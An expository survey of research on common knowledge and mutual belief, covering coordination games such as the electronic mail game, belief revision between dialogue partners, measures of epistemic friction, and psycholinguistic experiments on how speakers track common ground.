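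The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that about 10 percent of people with private knowledge tried to coordinate, compared with just under half of those with shared knowledge. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) review the research in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* and find that people are much more likely to coordinate after a public announcement than after messages that give them a few levels of knowledge. In one set of studies, people imagined being hunters who could catch large game together or small game alone. They were more willing to hunt the large game after a public smoke signal than after a series of one-way messages, and other scenarios gave similar results.

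People seem to have responded to how likely the other person was to join in. If only the full series of nested beliefs mattered, shared knowledge should have been as useless as private knowledge, and the loudspeaker should have added little if people needed only two or three levels.

They don't show that nested beliefs produce that response. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, objects that people may simply be sensitive to whether information is public in the everyday sense. De Freitas and colleagues agree that a public event could trigger coordination directly. Corals, for example, release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without having any beliefs about one another.

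### Reasoners with limited depth

Rubinstein thought the result clashed with intuition because theorists reason by mathematical induction and ordinary people don't. Strzalecki develops this suggestion into a theory in which people differ in how many steps of reasoning they can carry out. In the simplest version, people at level 0 don't reason and always turn up. People at level 1 choose the best response to level 0, and people at each higher level respond to some mixture of the levels below.

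At level 1, Bob turns up if he has a message and stays away otherwise. Suppose Ann is at level 2 and has heard nothing back from him. He will come anyway if he is at level 0, but at level 1 he will come only if her message arrived, which has a 9/19 chance. She should go if she thinks there is at least an 11/30 chance (about 37 percent) that he is at level 0. If she goes, the induction stops at its third step, and people who can reason further have no reason to restart it if they expect partners like her.

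Strzalecki proves a general version. If people at high levels give enough weight to partners well below them, there is some number of messages after which everybody can act, however many steps of reasoning they can carry out. This remains true if some people reason without limit, as long as they make up less than a third of the population and know it. But if everyone assumes their partner is exactly one level below them, the number of messages required rises with the level, and no number is enough for everybody.

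The theory fits the early rounds of Camerer's experiment well. For the later rounds, Strzalecki suggests that players may have revised their opinions of one another or learned to think further ahead, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The theory also depends heavily on how level-0 players, who don't reason, behave. If they stay away, so does everyone else. Strzalecki shows that they needn't be reckless, since they could wait for a fixed number of messages before acting. Still, the theory assumes that they are inclined to act and doesn't explain why.

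### The dispute over seventeen messages

Lederman goes further and argues that acting after several messages is perfectly sensible. Two generals who exchanged seventeen messages and then stayed in camp would have to tell their queen that they "just weren't ready to attack". A general who has just received his fourth message can admit that he and his colleague lack some levels of knowledge and still reason that the other general has received three, that any sensible person would attack after three, and that he should therefore attack too.

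On this view, the induction wrongly assumes that the players are commonly certain of each other's rationality. In step 3, Ann has to be certain that Bob is rational. In step 4, Bob has to be certain that Ann is rational and that she is certain he is rational. Each further step requires another level of certainty. Lederman gives a model in which the players have this certainty only up to some level.

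Suppose Bob has Ann's message and has heard nothing since his computer replied. He thinks it 60 percent likely that she is impulsive and turns up as soon as she has news, even if success is unlikely. Otherwise she is cautious and turns up only if she gets his reply. His chance of success is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 9/19, or about 0.79, so it is rational for him to go. It is also rational for a cautious Ann who has his reply to go if she thinks it 60 percent likely that he reasons this way and 40 percent likely that he is waiting for one more message. Both are then rational, and they succeed because Bob suspects that Ann might be irrational.

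Thomason replies that Lederman leaves out how much the generals stand to lose. If defeat would be a catastrophe and victory only moderately good, they should stay in camp. If defeat would be a minor nuisance and victory splendid, they should attack without sending any messages. In between, Thomason argues, messages can't help. A general who wasn't justified in attacking before he sent any isn't justified after thirteen, because he has no more reason to think that the other will attack. Some people in such a quandary eventually act out of impatience or hope, like the nervous driver at the intersection, but Thomason doesn't count this as rational.

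The chance of success Bob needs depends on how much he would lose by turning up alone. If he would lose 99 instead of 2, he would need a 99 percent chance, and 79 percent would be far too low. But the electronic mail game specifies its payoffs, and even there it seems intuitive that people may act after many messages.

Thomason's claim that messages change nothing is less convincing. The chance that the last message was lost is 0.53 at every stage. But if Ann's first message was lost, Bob has no news, whereas if her tenth was lost, he has received nine and may well be ready to act. The stages are alike only if he would stay away in both cases, which is what the induction was supposed to prove.

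Thomason also has to explain the pattern in Camerer's early rounds, where nobody held back after six messages. A quandary should divide people, as when some drivers pull out and others turn around. Frustration is an unlikely cause in Rubinstein's version of the game, because the computers exchange the messages and the players only read the totals. Thomason does say that the result seems quite natural for computer programs that maximize utility. Lederman could agree, as long as the programs are commonly certain that they all maximize utility.

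Lederman has difficulty explaining the later rounds, because if acting after six messages is plainly reasonable, it is odd that people stopped doing so after playing with partners who nearly all did it. Demski's discussion suggests that they stopped because each player wants only slightly more confirmation than the other requires, much as each shop wants to charge slightly less than its rivals. People who misjudge each other may therefore meet quite often, but they will meet less often as they learn each other's habits. Lederman can accept this explanation, since the players in it also lack common certainty of rationality at the start. But then the number of messages that makes it reasonable to act depends on what the players believe about each other, and in some groups seventeen may not be enough.

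## How a mutual belief is withdrawn during dialogue

The organizer has announced that Thursday's meeting is in room 1, so Ann assumes by default that she and Bob mutually believe this. On his way out, Bob says, "See you in room 2." Ann now has to notice that something is wrong, work out what, and decide which of her beliefs to give up. She also has to let Bob know, or they may agree about the room and still be wrong about what the other believes.

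### Finding the fault

Nothing changes if Ann isn't listening closely, but if she notices the mismatch, she can think of four explanations. Suppose she mishears one room number in a hundred and, before Bob spoke, would have assigned the probabilities in the second column.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of hearing "room 2" | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect room 1, so Ann misheard | 90% | 1% | 8% |
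| The meeting has moved, and only Bob knows | 6% | 100% | 55% |
| Bob heard the announcement but mixed up the rooms | 1% | 100% | 9% |
| Nobody told Bob, and he assumes it's in the usual room | 3% | 100% | 28% |

After Bob's remark, Ann's confidence that the meeting is in room 1 falls from 94 to 45 percent. Her confidence that she and Bob mutually believe it falls much further, from 90 to 8 percent, because his remark is better evidence of what he believes than of where the meeting is. Unless she misheard him, they had no such mutual belief even before he spoke, and she is withdrawing only her one-sided belief that they did.

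The table also helps her decide what to ask. If Bob repeats "room 2", she can practically rule out having misheard him, but the probability that the meeting has moved rises only to 60 percent. More repetitions won't raise it further, since he would repeat himself just as firmly if he had mixed up the rooms, so "Who told you?" is a better question. On a bad phone line, where she mishears one room number in ten, mishearing would be the most likely explanation, at 47 percent, and she should start by asking him to repeat himself.

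Agents who use Walker's ranks can look for the fault in a similar way, by going through the assumptions behind the belief.

### Choosing what to drop

This calculation works only because Ann allowed for error. Let A be the proposition that the meeting is in room 1, and E the event that she hears Bob's remark. After conditioning on E, her new probability for A is P(A and E) divided by P(E). If P(A) had been 1, these would be equal, and her new probability would still be 1 whatever Bob said. If she had also given his remark a probability of 0, the division would be undefined. This is a problem for Thomason's view that practical beliefs have a probability of 1 within a decision, because Ann would need some way other than conditioning to reopen the question.

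A graded belief can be withdrawn gradually by lowering its probability, but this requires a joint model of everything that could have gone wrong. Changing one error rate in the table was enough to make a different explanation the most likely. If several facts are in doubt, Ann also has to know which errors tend to occur together. For example, if Bob missed the announcement, he probably missed both the starting time and the room.

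On the default view, Bob's remark is an abnormality, so Ann stops supposing that he expects room 1. She keeps her other suppositions, perhaps including the one that Bob thinks she expects room 1. That supposition is right if he knows she missed the news and wrong if he thinks she got it. Defaults alone don't settle what she should now believe about the room, because her old belief normally persists, but speakers also normally believe what they say and are right. She needs priorities like those in Appelt and Konolige's hierarchy to choose between these defaults.

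Walker's ranks also provide priorities. What Bob says is linguistic evidence, so it defeats Ann's default. If he had said only "It isn't in room 1," the ranks would still give her a reason to drop room 1, but they wouldn't determine which room to expect instead.

The standard theory of belief revision doesn't settle this either. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed its eight postulates in 1985. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, list them as background to their own work. In words, they come to this:

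- The agent believes the new information afterwards (*success*).
- Her beliefs are consistent afterwards, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- If the new information fits what she already believes, she adds it, draws the consequences and gives up nothing.
- She believes everything that follows from her beliefs, and the wording of the information makes no difference.
- Revising by "p and q" gives the same result as revising by p and then adding q, provided that q is consistent with the outcome of the first revision.

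The success postulate is a poor rule for dialogue, because it would make Ann believe whatever she hears. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added postulates for repeated revision in 1997. One requires that if a second piece of information contradicts the first, the agent ends up believing what she would have believed if she had heard only the second.

Ann can work out what to believe instead of room 1 if she ranks whole situations by plausibility. She believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible ones. Before Bob speaks, the most plausible situation is one where they both expect room 1. Once she accepts that he expects room 2, she moves to the most plausible situation where he does, perhaps one where the meeting has moved. This gives her a new belief as well as a reason to drop the old one. If it were equally plausible that nobody told Bob, she would suspend judgment about the room and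 ask.

If Ann regards her source as infallible, she can rule out the situations that conflict with what it tells her. If she only trusts it, she should instead rank them as less plausible, so that she can return to them if the source turns out to be wrong. Van Benthem and Smets survey logics that model such changes in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*. In *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth*, Baltag and Smets (2011) ask what happens when true information keeps arriving, some of it about people's beliefs, and give two conditions under which beliefs settle on the truth. Information about beliefs is awkward because accepting it can make it false. If Bob tells Ann, "It's in room 2, and you don't believe it," he may be right when he speaks, but the second half becomes false as soon as she accepts the first.

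An earlier paper, *Group belief dynamics under iterated revision* (2009), applies this approach to the muddy children puzzle. It assumes that the announcements are true and commonly believed to be true, but not that their truth is common knowledge. Under this weaker assumption, repeated public revisions may reach a fixed point or keep cycling.

### When both give way

So far, only Ann has changed her mind. Now suppose their messages cross. Ann writes "See you in room 1" while Bob writes "See you in room 2." Each trusts the other and switches to the other's room without saying so. Ann now expects room 2 and Bob expects room 1, so they still disagree, and they are worse off than before because each now thinks they agree.

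Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, in *Belief Revision Games*, study groups whose members all revise at the same time, over and over. They define six policies, which differ in how much weight an agent gives to her own beliefs. One can work out from the definitions what happens to two agents who disagree about a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the meeting is in room 2:

- Under the two policies that put the other's view first, they swap beliefs at every step, forever.
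- Under the two that weigh both views equally, both lose their opinion.
- Under the two that put one's own view first, neither moves.

None of the six gets Ann and Bob to agree on a room, because if both apply the same rule to opposite beliefs at the same time, and the rule favors neither room, they can't end up with the same one.

In larger groups, a majority can break the tie. Schwind and colleagues describe three students guessing which topics will be on an exam. One expects binary search, and the other two, who are friends with this student but not with each other, think it won't be on the exam. All three give their friends' views the same weight as their own. After the first round of emails, the two doubters have no opinion about binary search, because each has heard only from the student who disagreed. They return to their original view in the second round, and all three then agree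 that binary search won't be on the exam.

For two people, taking turns is the simplest solution. If Ann replies "Oh, room 2, then," Bob hears this before he revises and has no reason to switch. In *Communication among agents*, Tallon, Vergnaud and Zamir find that agents whose beliefs contradict each other may still disagree after communicating, and that the order of communication can matter. Some earlier simulations of conversational repair avoided the problem by having one speaker who never gives way and another who accepts everything. A thesis, *Does non-stoic belief revision explain how people reach mutual understanding in conversation?*, lets both revise. Its simulated hearers can check their interpretations with questions like "You mean room 2?", and the two speakers' beliefs then become more alike. But the hearers don't always ask when one would expect them to.

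Sharing probabilities also prevents swapping if both people treat them as evidence. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that two people can reach agreement by repeatedly telling each other their current probabilities and updating on what they hear. The number of steps is finite but sometimes large. Each person adds the other's information to her own instead of replacing it, so they don't swap. As in Aumann's theorem, they have to start from the same probabilities.

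Jin, Thielscher and Zhang, in *Mutual Belief Revision*, break the tie by how firmly each agent holds a belief. Each agent ranks the possible worlds. A rank of 0 means that she takes the world to be a live possibility, and higher ranks mean stronger disbelief. The firmness of a belief is the lowest rank of any world in which it is false. The agents then revise in two stages:

1. They find the smallest number r for which some world has a rank of at most r for both of them. Each produces a weakened version of her ranking, in which every world with a rank of r or less gets 0. This sets aside all beliefs with a firmness of r or less.
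2. Each combines her original ranking with the other's weakened one. If the other's weakened rank for a world is above 0, she adds it to her own. If it is 0, she subtracts from her own rank the lowest rank she gave to any such world, so that at least one of them ends at 0.

In one of their examples, adapted to the meeting, Ann believes "noon" with firmness 3 and "room 1" with firmness 1. Bob believes "noon" with firmness 1 and "room 2" with firmness 3.

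| World | Ann before | Bob before | Ann after | Bob after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 at noon | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Room 2 at noon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room 1 at another time | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Room 2 at another time | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Here r is 1, because "room 2 at noon" has rank 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob. So Ann passes on only "noon", Bob passes on only "room 2", and both end up believing "room 2 at noon". They can't swap rooms, because they set aside the weaker belief before they exchange anything.

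If both believe "noon" with firmness 3 and hold opposing beliefs about the room with firmness 2, both set those opposing beliefs aside. They then exchange nothing about the room, so each keeps her original view, however often they repeat the process. Jin and colleagues accept this outcome because people don't always agree after hearing each other out.

The method requires a common scale, so that Ann's 1 is a weaker belief than Bob's 3. It also changes the firmness of beliefs in odd ways. In the table, Ann's belief in "noon" drops from 3 to 2 although Bob agrees with her about the time. In the stand-off, their belief in "noon" rises from 3 to 6, and a second exchange would raise it to 12 without any new evidence. Because the model has no nested beliefs, it can show that Ann and Bob have reached a shared belief but not that the belief is mutual.

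### Making the change mutual

Suppose Ann accepts that the meeting is in room 2 but says nothing. Thielscher and Son model private changes of this kind. In one of their examples, two agents mutually believe p, and then one of them comes to believe that p is false. The other's beliefs don't change, including those about the first agent. So if Bob knows that Ann was expecting room 1, he will still think she is, and he may go there to fetch her.

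Ann's silence does no harm if Bob has assumed that she knew about the move. He already thinks they mutually believe it's in room 2, and her private change makes him right. But Ann often can't tell what he has assumed, and saying "Oh, room 2, I had room 1" takes little effort. If he hears her, the exchange is open to both of them and can support every level of belief at once, as in Lewis's account. A bare "OK" would leave him less sure that she has given up room 1.

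In *Mutual Enrichment for Agents Through Nested Belief Change*, Perrussel, Thévenin and Meyer (2006) build such replies into a protocol for software agents. When one agent tells another something, the receiver must answer with Accept or Deny. Suppose Bob tells Ann "room 2" and names the organizer as his source. She accepts if nothing she believes conflicts with it, or if she trusts the organizer more than any source she has for room 1. Otherwise she refuses, even if she trusts the two sources equally. If she accepts, Bob concludes that she now believes it. If she refuses, he concludes that she believes the opposite and trusts her source at least as much as his, so a refusal also corrects his beliefs about her. The protocol represents only beliefs of depth two, so it doesn't cover what Ann thinks Bob has learned from her reply.

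A retraction also changes what a speaker publicly stands by. Asher and Lascarides discuss this exchange:

| Remark | A's commitment afterwards | B's commitment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A: "It's raining." | It's raining | None |
| B: "No, it's not." | It's raining | It isn't raining |
| A: "Oh, you're right." | It isn't raining | It isn't raining |

In their theory, speakers stay committed to what they have said unless they disavow it. When A says "Oh, you're right", A acknowledges B's correction and changes their mind, so A's last remark replaces the first commitment. In the earlier example about C, A never presents the praise as a correction of the insult, so A remains committed to both, which is a contradiction.

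Strictly, A and B withdraw nothing they had agreed on, because B never accepted that it was raining. If B had accepted it earlier, "No, it's not" would also have to cancel B's own commitment. A is now committed to the claim that it is not raining, even if B has not persuaded A. They mutually believe this claim only by default, because people normally mean what they say.

*FIPA Communicative Acts in Defeasible Logic* (Boella, Governatori and colleagues) gives rules for retraction in FIPA, a standard for messages between software agents. By default, sending an "inform" message counts as informing someone. If the speaker later retracts the message, it no longer counts as informing, and the logic also withdraws every conclusion that depended on it, such as that the speaker believes the message and wants the hearer to believe it. Retracting only the content would require further rules to remove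 these conclusions. An agent can also concede a point, which commits it only to no longer believing the opposite. Ann could concede that Bob may be right about room 2 without yet expecting the meeting there.

### What silence shows

The longer Ann waits to object, the more the two of them will have to undo. By Wednesday, they may have booked a projector for one of the rooms and told a visitor how to find that room. This is Walker's reason for the collaborative principle, which requires people to show a discrepancy as soon as they detect it.

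On his radio show, Harry tells Joe there's no reason he shouldn't have had an individual retirement account for the previous year. Joe immediately objects, "Well I thought they just started this year," so Harry can deal with the objection before he gives any advice that depends on the account.

By the same principle, Ann's silence is also evidence that she agrees, and it is better evidence if she usually speaks up when she disagrees. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Ann still expects room 1 after his remark. Her silence lowers that chance to about 1 percent if she would object 95 percent of the time in that case, but only to 11 percent if she would object half the time.

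Boella and colleagues use a stronger rule for dialogues in which one party tries to persuade the other. The hearer counts as publicly believing a statement unless he explicitly challenges it. This is a reasonable way to track what he has left unchallenged, but not challenging a statement is weaker evidence that he privately believes it.

The principle doesn't help with a discrepancy that nobody has detected. Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, report how common such discrepancies are in the Map Task, a collection of 128 dialogues in which one person describes a route to another whose map is slightly different. They use existing labels, made with GPT-5, that record what the speaker and the hearer took each of 13,077 expressions to refer to. Overall, 1.8 percent of the expressions were misunderstood, but the rate was 12 percent for landmarks that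 appear twice on one map and once on the other. These landmarks account for 7 percent of the expressions and nearly half of the misunderstandings. If the speaker means one of two meadows and the hearer's map has only one, both can confidently keep talking about different places.

Zhu and colleagues also followed each landmark through the whole dialogue. Speaker and hearer reached agreement and later lost it on 39 percent of the duplicated landmarks, but on only 10 percent of the landmarks that were the same on both maps. For the latter, only 0.2 percent of the expressions were misunderstood, so it was reasonable to take silence as agreement. When a description fits two things, speakers should check even if the hearer sounds sure.

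### Epistemic friction

*Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (Obiso, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how strongly people resist changing a belief. It defines *friction* as 1 minus the *alignment* between an agent's beliefs and a new statement. In the simplest version, alignment is the share of situations the agent considers possible in which the statement is true and fits the evidence. If Ann considers ten situations possible, and the statement "the meeting is in room 2" is true and fits the evidence in one of them, the friction is 0.9.

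They represent beliefs and statements as lists of numbers and measure alignment by the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 if the lists point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. In their example, a participant believes that a red block and a blue block weigh 10 grams each, which gives the list [10, 10, 0, 0, 0]. Each entry represents how strongly the participant believes in a block's correct weight, not the weight itself. Someone suggests that the blue block might not weigh 10 grams, which becomes [0, −10, 0, 0, 0]. The cosine is −0.71. With its two tuning coefficients set to 1, the rule adds 0.71 times the objection to the belief, so the blue entry falls from 10 to 2.9 and the red one stays at 10.

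They tested the rule on the Weights Task, in which groups of three use a balance scale to work out the weights of five blocks. For each of four groups, they tracked the beliefs of the person who spoke least, updating them after each relevant statement by the others. They then trained a regression on three groups to predict the final weights from these beliefs, and tested it on the fourth. The typical error was between 2 and 3 grams for three groups and nearly 8 grams for the other, whose dialogue was short and had few updates. Errors were much larger when the coefficients were close to zero, meaning almost no friction.

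These results provide little evidence about how people revise their beliefs. Every group reached the same correct answer, so a program that ignored the dialogue and repeated the answer from the training groups would have made no errors. Obiso and colleagues did not compare their method with any other.

The measure also doesn't distinguish unfamiliar information from unwelcome information. If Ann's list contains only the room and Bob tells her the time, the cosine is 0 and the rule changes nothing, although she has no reason to resist. In the experiment, they started the unknown weights at small random values so that updates would have an effect. They also define friction in logical terms, which avoids this problem. Friction then occurs only when an agent can't reach her new beliefs just by ruling out situations she considered possible.

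Related work on language models treats friction as a reason to intervene. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025) defines a *frictive state* as one in which collaborators have contradictory beliefs about something that matters to the task, which may block their progress. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs*, propose training models to choose when to delay a task to prevent a worse mistake. The interventions include clarifying ("Which room 2, the one upstairs?"), verifying ("Who told you?") and challenging ("But they're painting room 2").

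In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026) add nested beliefs. For each expression in the Map Task, they record what the speaker meant, what the hearer understood, and what each thinks the other has in mind. They can then distinguish misunderstandings that nobody has noticed, that one person has noticed, and that both have noticed. They call the last case "mutual awareness", but it requires only that each person has noticed the misunderstanding, as Ann and Bob both had when their messages crossed.

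Their system found 65 percent of the misunderstandings in the test dialogues, but only 26 percent without the part that uses nested beliefs. The drop may partly reflect how the system sorts its cases. An observer who knew what the speaker meant and what the hearer understood could spot a misunderstanding without nested beliefs, but would need them to tell whether the speaker or the hearer had noticed it.

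Zhu and colleagues also trained a language model to decide when to intervene, giving it a summary of what its participant could tell about the state of the conversation. Two methods based on friction scored about 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for ordinary training on preferred responses. But the untrained model scored 0.41 with the same summary, and about 0.5 with five worked examples added. Without the summary, the untrained model and the two friction-trained ones scored 0.06 to 0.07 lower. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the model an explicit record of the beliefs involved rather than from training it on friction.

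## Whether people track common ground in degrees

After telling Bob about the room, Ann might remember only that he now knows. Or she might be surer that he knows if he repeated the room number than if he just nodded. Psychologists have defended both possibilities. Galati and Brennan (2010), in *Attenuating information in spoken communication*, propose that speakers can often manage with a "one-bit" model of a partner, which records, for example, whether this person has heard the story before. Brennan and Joy Hanna had suggested something similar in 2009. Sarah Brown-Schmidt's research overview, *Memory for Conversation*, defends a gradient theory, on which information can be common ground to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how it became shared.

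The one-bit hypothesis explains how speakers could take listeners into account quickly enough for ordinary speech. Consulting a detailed model of the listener seems too slow, but a single yes-or-no fact is easy to keep in mind. A bilingual speaker, for example, has little trouble keeping to the one language that a listener understands.

Both hypotheses imply that Ann will explain less to Bob than to someone who hasn't heard about the room. They make different predictions about the people she has told. If she keeps one bit for each of them, she should explain the same amount to all of them, however they responded. If she keeps a degree, she should explain more to those who gave weaker evidence of having understood.

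### A cartoon told three times

Galati and Brennan recruited 20 groups of three students who didn't know each other. In each group, one student watched a three-minute Road Runner cartoon, then told the story twice to one listener and once to a second. The second listener heard it either last or between the first listener's two tellings. If speakers shorten a story because they have told it before, they should shorten it for the second listener too, but if they do so because the listener has heard it, they should shorten it only when retelling it to the first.

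The speakers shortened the story only for the old listener. Of 85 listed events in the cartoon, they mentioned about two fewer to the old listener than to the new one, and they used 0.9 fewer words per event. With the new listener, neither number differed reliably from the first telling.

Galati and Brennan also cut identical words out of the recordings and asked 40 other students to rate how clear they sounded, on a scale from 1 to 5. The words averaged 3.67 when the speaker retold the story to a new listener and 3.38 when the speaker retold it to someone who had already heard it. The difference was reliable across the raters, but only marginally reliable across the 24 expressions tested. The length of the words didn't depend on the listener.

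These effects are small, perhaps partly because the instructions asked for as much detail as possible every time. They are good evidence that speakers take account of who has heard what, but not that speakers record this as a single bit. Every listener had heard either the whole story from this speaker or none of it, so even a speaker with a finely graded record would have used only two values. Galati and Brennan acknowledge that it isn't clear how simple the record has to be. They also point out that no listener had heard the story from anyone else, so the experiment can't distinguish tracking what the listener knows from tracking what speaker and listener mutually know.

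A better test would include listeners who had heard the story but might have missed some of it. *Compensating for an Inattentive Audience* describes experiments of this kind. Speakers learned names for cartoon monsters with two partners, who were secretly working with the experimenters. For half of the speakers, one partner behaved inattentively. Speakers later described the monsters more fully to that partner than to the other if the inattention occurred while they were learning the names, but not if it occurred during an unrelated task beforehand.

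Neither a single bit recording that a partner was present for the names nor a general impression that the partner is a poor listener can explain this result. But speakers might have kept one bit for each monster, recording whether they thought the inattentive partner had caught its name, and used longer descriptions only for monsters whose names they thought the partner had missed.

### Hidden game pieces

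Brown-Schmidt tested the gradient theory directly in an experiment published in 2012. Participants played a game with an experimenter who couldn't see some of their pieces. Sometimes a participant told the experimenter what a hidden piece was. The experimenter then used a description that briefly fitted both that piece and one they could both see. For instance, if they could both see one pig and only the participant could see another, "the pig with the…" could mean either until the next word.

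Brown-Schmidt tracked the participants' eyes during these moments and took the logarithm of the ratio of looks at the hidden piece to looks at the visible one. A value of 0 means participants looked equally often at both, and a negative value means they favored the visible piece. Participants were more likely to consider the hidden piece if the experimenter had asked what it was. Clear feedback that the experimenter had understood the answer also influenced this effect, but more weakly.

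If participants kept one bit for each piece, and always set it once they had named the piece, neither the question nor the feedback should have mattered. The result therefore favors degrees, although the pattern is slightly odd, because on Walker's scale feedback that shows understanding is better evidence than a question, which shows only that somebody wants to know. Participants may look more at a piece after a question because the question makes it more interesting to them.

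Independent evidence suggests that eye movements can mislead, because a listener may glance at an object that only they can see without thinking that the speaker could mean it. *What do you know?* (Sikos, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2019) recorded the brain activity of people who heard instructions such as "Click on the brontosaurus with the boots." A second brontosaurus, with a purse, was visible to both speaker and listener, visible only to the listener, or absent. When a word could refer to two things, the brain normally shows a distinctive response about 300 to 400 milliseconds after the word begins. Here, the response appeared only when both people could see the second brontosaurus.

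This objection is weaker against Brown-Schmidt's experiment than against studies that compare private objects with shared ones, because her participants had told the experimenter about the hidden piece in every case. But the question may still have drawn their attention to the piece.

### Degrees, doubts and lapses

Suppose participants behave, on average, as if a piece were 70 percent shared. At least four different states of mind could be responsible:

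- They give the piece an intermediate status between private and shared.
- They regard common ground as all-or-nothing, and are 70 percent sure that the piece belongs to it.
- They keep a yes-or-no record, and have marked seven pieces in ten as shared.
- They keep no record of common ground, but have a moderately strong memory of talking about the piece with the experimenter.

Psychologists don't always separate uncertainty about whether something is shared from a mutual belief that itself comes in degrees. *The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication* (Heller and Brown-Schmidt, 2023) explains probabilistic common ground as information that people consider to be common ground with a certain probability, which is the first of these. Both could lead to the same eye movements.

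A yes-or-no record that people sometimes fail to update is just as hard to rule out. Suppose participants look at a hidden piece 40 percent of the time if they have marked it as shared, and 10 percent of the time if they haven't. If a question raises the chance that they mark it from 60 to 90 percent, their average rate of looking rises from 28 to 37 percent. So Brown-Schmidt's result is evidence only against a yes-or-no record that people always update.

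In principle, data from single trials could separate these explanations. Lapses should produce a mixture of two kinds of trial, whereas a stable degree should produce a single, intermediate kind. This analysis is difficult because it needs a measure that gives consistent results for the same person, and *Memory for Conversation* reports that the eye-movement measures in a large study of individual differences had very low internal reliability.

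### Memory without a record of common ground

Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, defend the fourth explanation. They distinguish two things a speaker must do before mentioning Jessica. The first is *commonality assessment*, judging whether the listener knows her, and a mistake here leads to the reply "Who's Jessica?" The second is *message formation*, which includes deciding whether to say "Jessica" or "my friend Jessica Smith", and a mistake here leads to the reply "Which Jessica?"

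Clark and Marshall proposed that people judge what is common ground using a "reference diary", a mental log of events and who was present at them. Horton and Gerrig object that nobody could keep such a log for a group. If Beth tells four friends that she is quitting her job, each of them would have to make sure that all the others had listened and understood, and label the memory accordingly. Evan, one of the four, more likely just remembers that Alan looked shocked and David laughed. If nothing in his memory connects the news with Claire, he may later be unable to recall that she heard it too.

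When Evan next meets Alan, seeing him may bring the news to mind, while seeing Claire may not. Since some memories are stronger than others, this account predicts graded behavior without assuming that Evan has graded beliefs about what Claire knows. It also offers a simple explanation of the game with the hidden pieces, because a question gives the participant another memory connecting the piece with the experimenter. In *People as contexts in conversation*, Brown-Schmidt, Yoon and Ryskin similarly compare conversational partners to the surroundings that help people retrieve memories. They argue that attention and memory limit how well people connect information with a partner.

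Such memories will often be stronger in one partner than in the other. *Memory for Conversation* describes a study in which pairs discussed a series of pictures. The odds that someone later recognized a picture were 2.64 times as high if that person had described it than if the partner had. If listeners recognized half of the pictures, for example, the people who described them would recognize about 73 percent. So Ann will tend to remember what she told Bob better than he does, and she may rely on common ground that he has forgotten.

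Memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however. Brown-Schmidt and Horton reported in 2014 that they had failed to replicate Horton's 2007 finding about how memories associated with a partner affect picture naming. Studies of amnesia also suggest that different uses of common ground depend on different kinds of memory. Heller and Brown-Schmidt describe people with severe amnesia who can still settle on short names for abstract shapes with a partner. But if someone mentions something and refers to it again about 40 seconds later, these people fail to treat it as mutually known.

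### Weighing two points of view

Intermediate behavior can also arise when people combine two points of view, even if neither contains any degrees. In 2016, Heller, Christopher Parisien and Suzanne Stevenson proposed a model of this kind. As Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2021) explain, it combines a person's own perspective with the partner's and gives each a weight. In a simple form, the probability that a listener takes the speaker to mean a particular object is:

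w × (its probability from the speaker's view) + (1 − w) × (its probability from the listener's view)

The weight w ranges from 0, where the listener is completely egocentric, to 1, where the listener considers only what the speaker can see. Hawkins and colleagues report that giving the two views roughly equal weight fits earlier results better than either extreme.

Suppose a listener can see three stars of different sizes, and the largest is hidden from the speaker. When the speaker says "the big star", the middle-sized one is the right choice from the speaker's view and the largest is the right choice from the listener's. If the listener gives the two views equal weight, each of these two stars gets a probability of one half. Only the weight is a matter of degree here, because the listener knows that the speaker can't see the largest star and so doesn't treat it as half shared.

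The model can explain the results of an experiment described by Heller and Brown-Schmidt, in which speakers had to refer to an ordinary crayon that lay near another crayon shaped like a Lego block. When both people knew that the second object was a crayon, speakers added a distinguishing word, as in "the darker crayon", 94 percent of the time. When the second object was a real Lego block, they did so only 13 percent of the time. When only the speaker knew that the apparent block was a crayon, the rate was 65 percent.

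A speaker who considered only their own view should add the word 94 percent of the time, and one who considered only the listener's should add it 13 percent of the time. The observed rate of 65 percent is 64 percent of the way from 13 to 94, so speakers gave their own view an estimated weight of about 0.64. This agrees with Ryskin and colleagues (2020), who found that people give more weight to their own perspective when speaking and to their partner's when listening. In that study, both speakers and listeners came to rely more on the partner's perspective over time.

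But the 65 percent is ambiguous in the same way as the eye movements. Speakers would also produce it if they adopted the listener's view completely about a third of the time and forgot it otherwise. On each occasion, a speaker either says "darker" or doesn't, so we can't tell from the average whether speakers weighed both views each time or used just one.

A sharper test is how early listeners identify the object a speaker means. Suppose a speaker says "the big block" about a display with a large and a small block and a large and a small triangle, but can't see the small triangle. Because the speaker sees only one triangle, they would need "big" only to tell the two blocks apart. The listener sees two triangles, so from their own view "big" could just as well introduce a triangle. If listeners give the speaker's view any weight, they should start to favor the big block before they hear "block".

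*The Role Of Perspective In Identifying Domains Of Reference* (Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus, 2008) found that listeners use common ground from the earliest moments to narrow down what a speaker might be referring to. *Spontaneous perspective-taking in real-time language comprehension* (Wei, Wan and Tanenhaus, 2024) used similar instructions from a virtual speaker and presents its results as evidence that listeners do this spontaneously.

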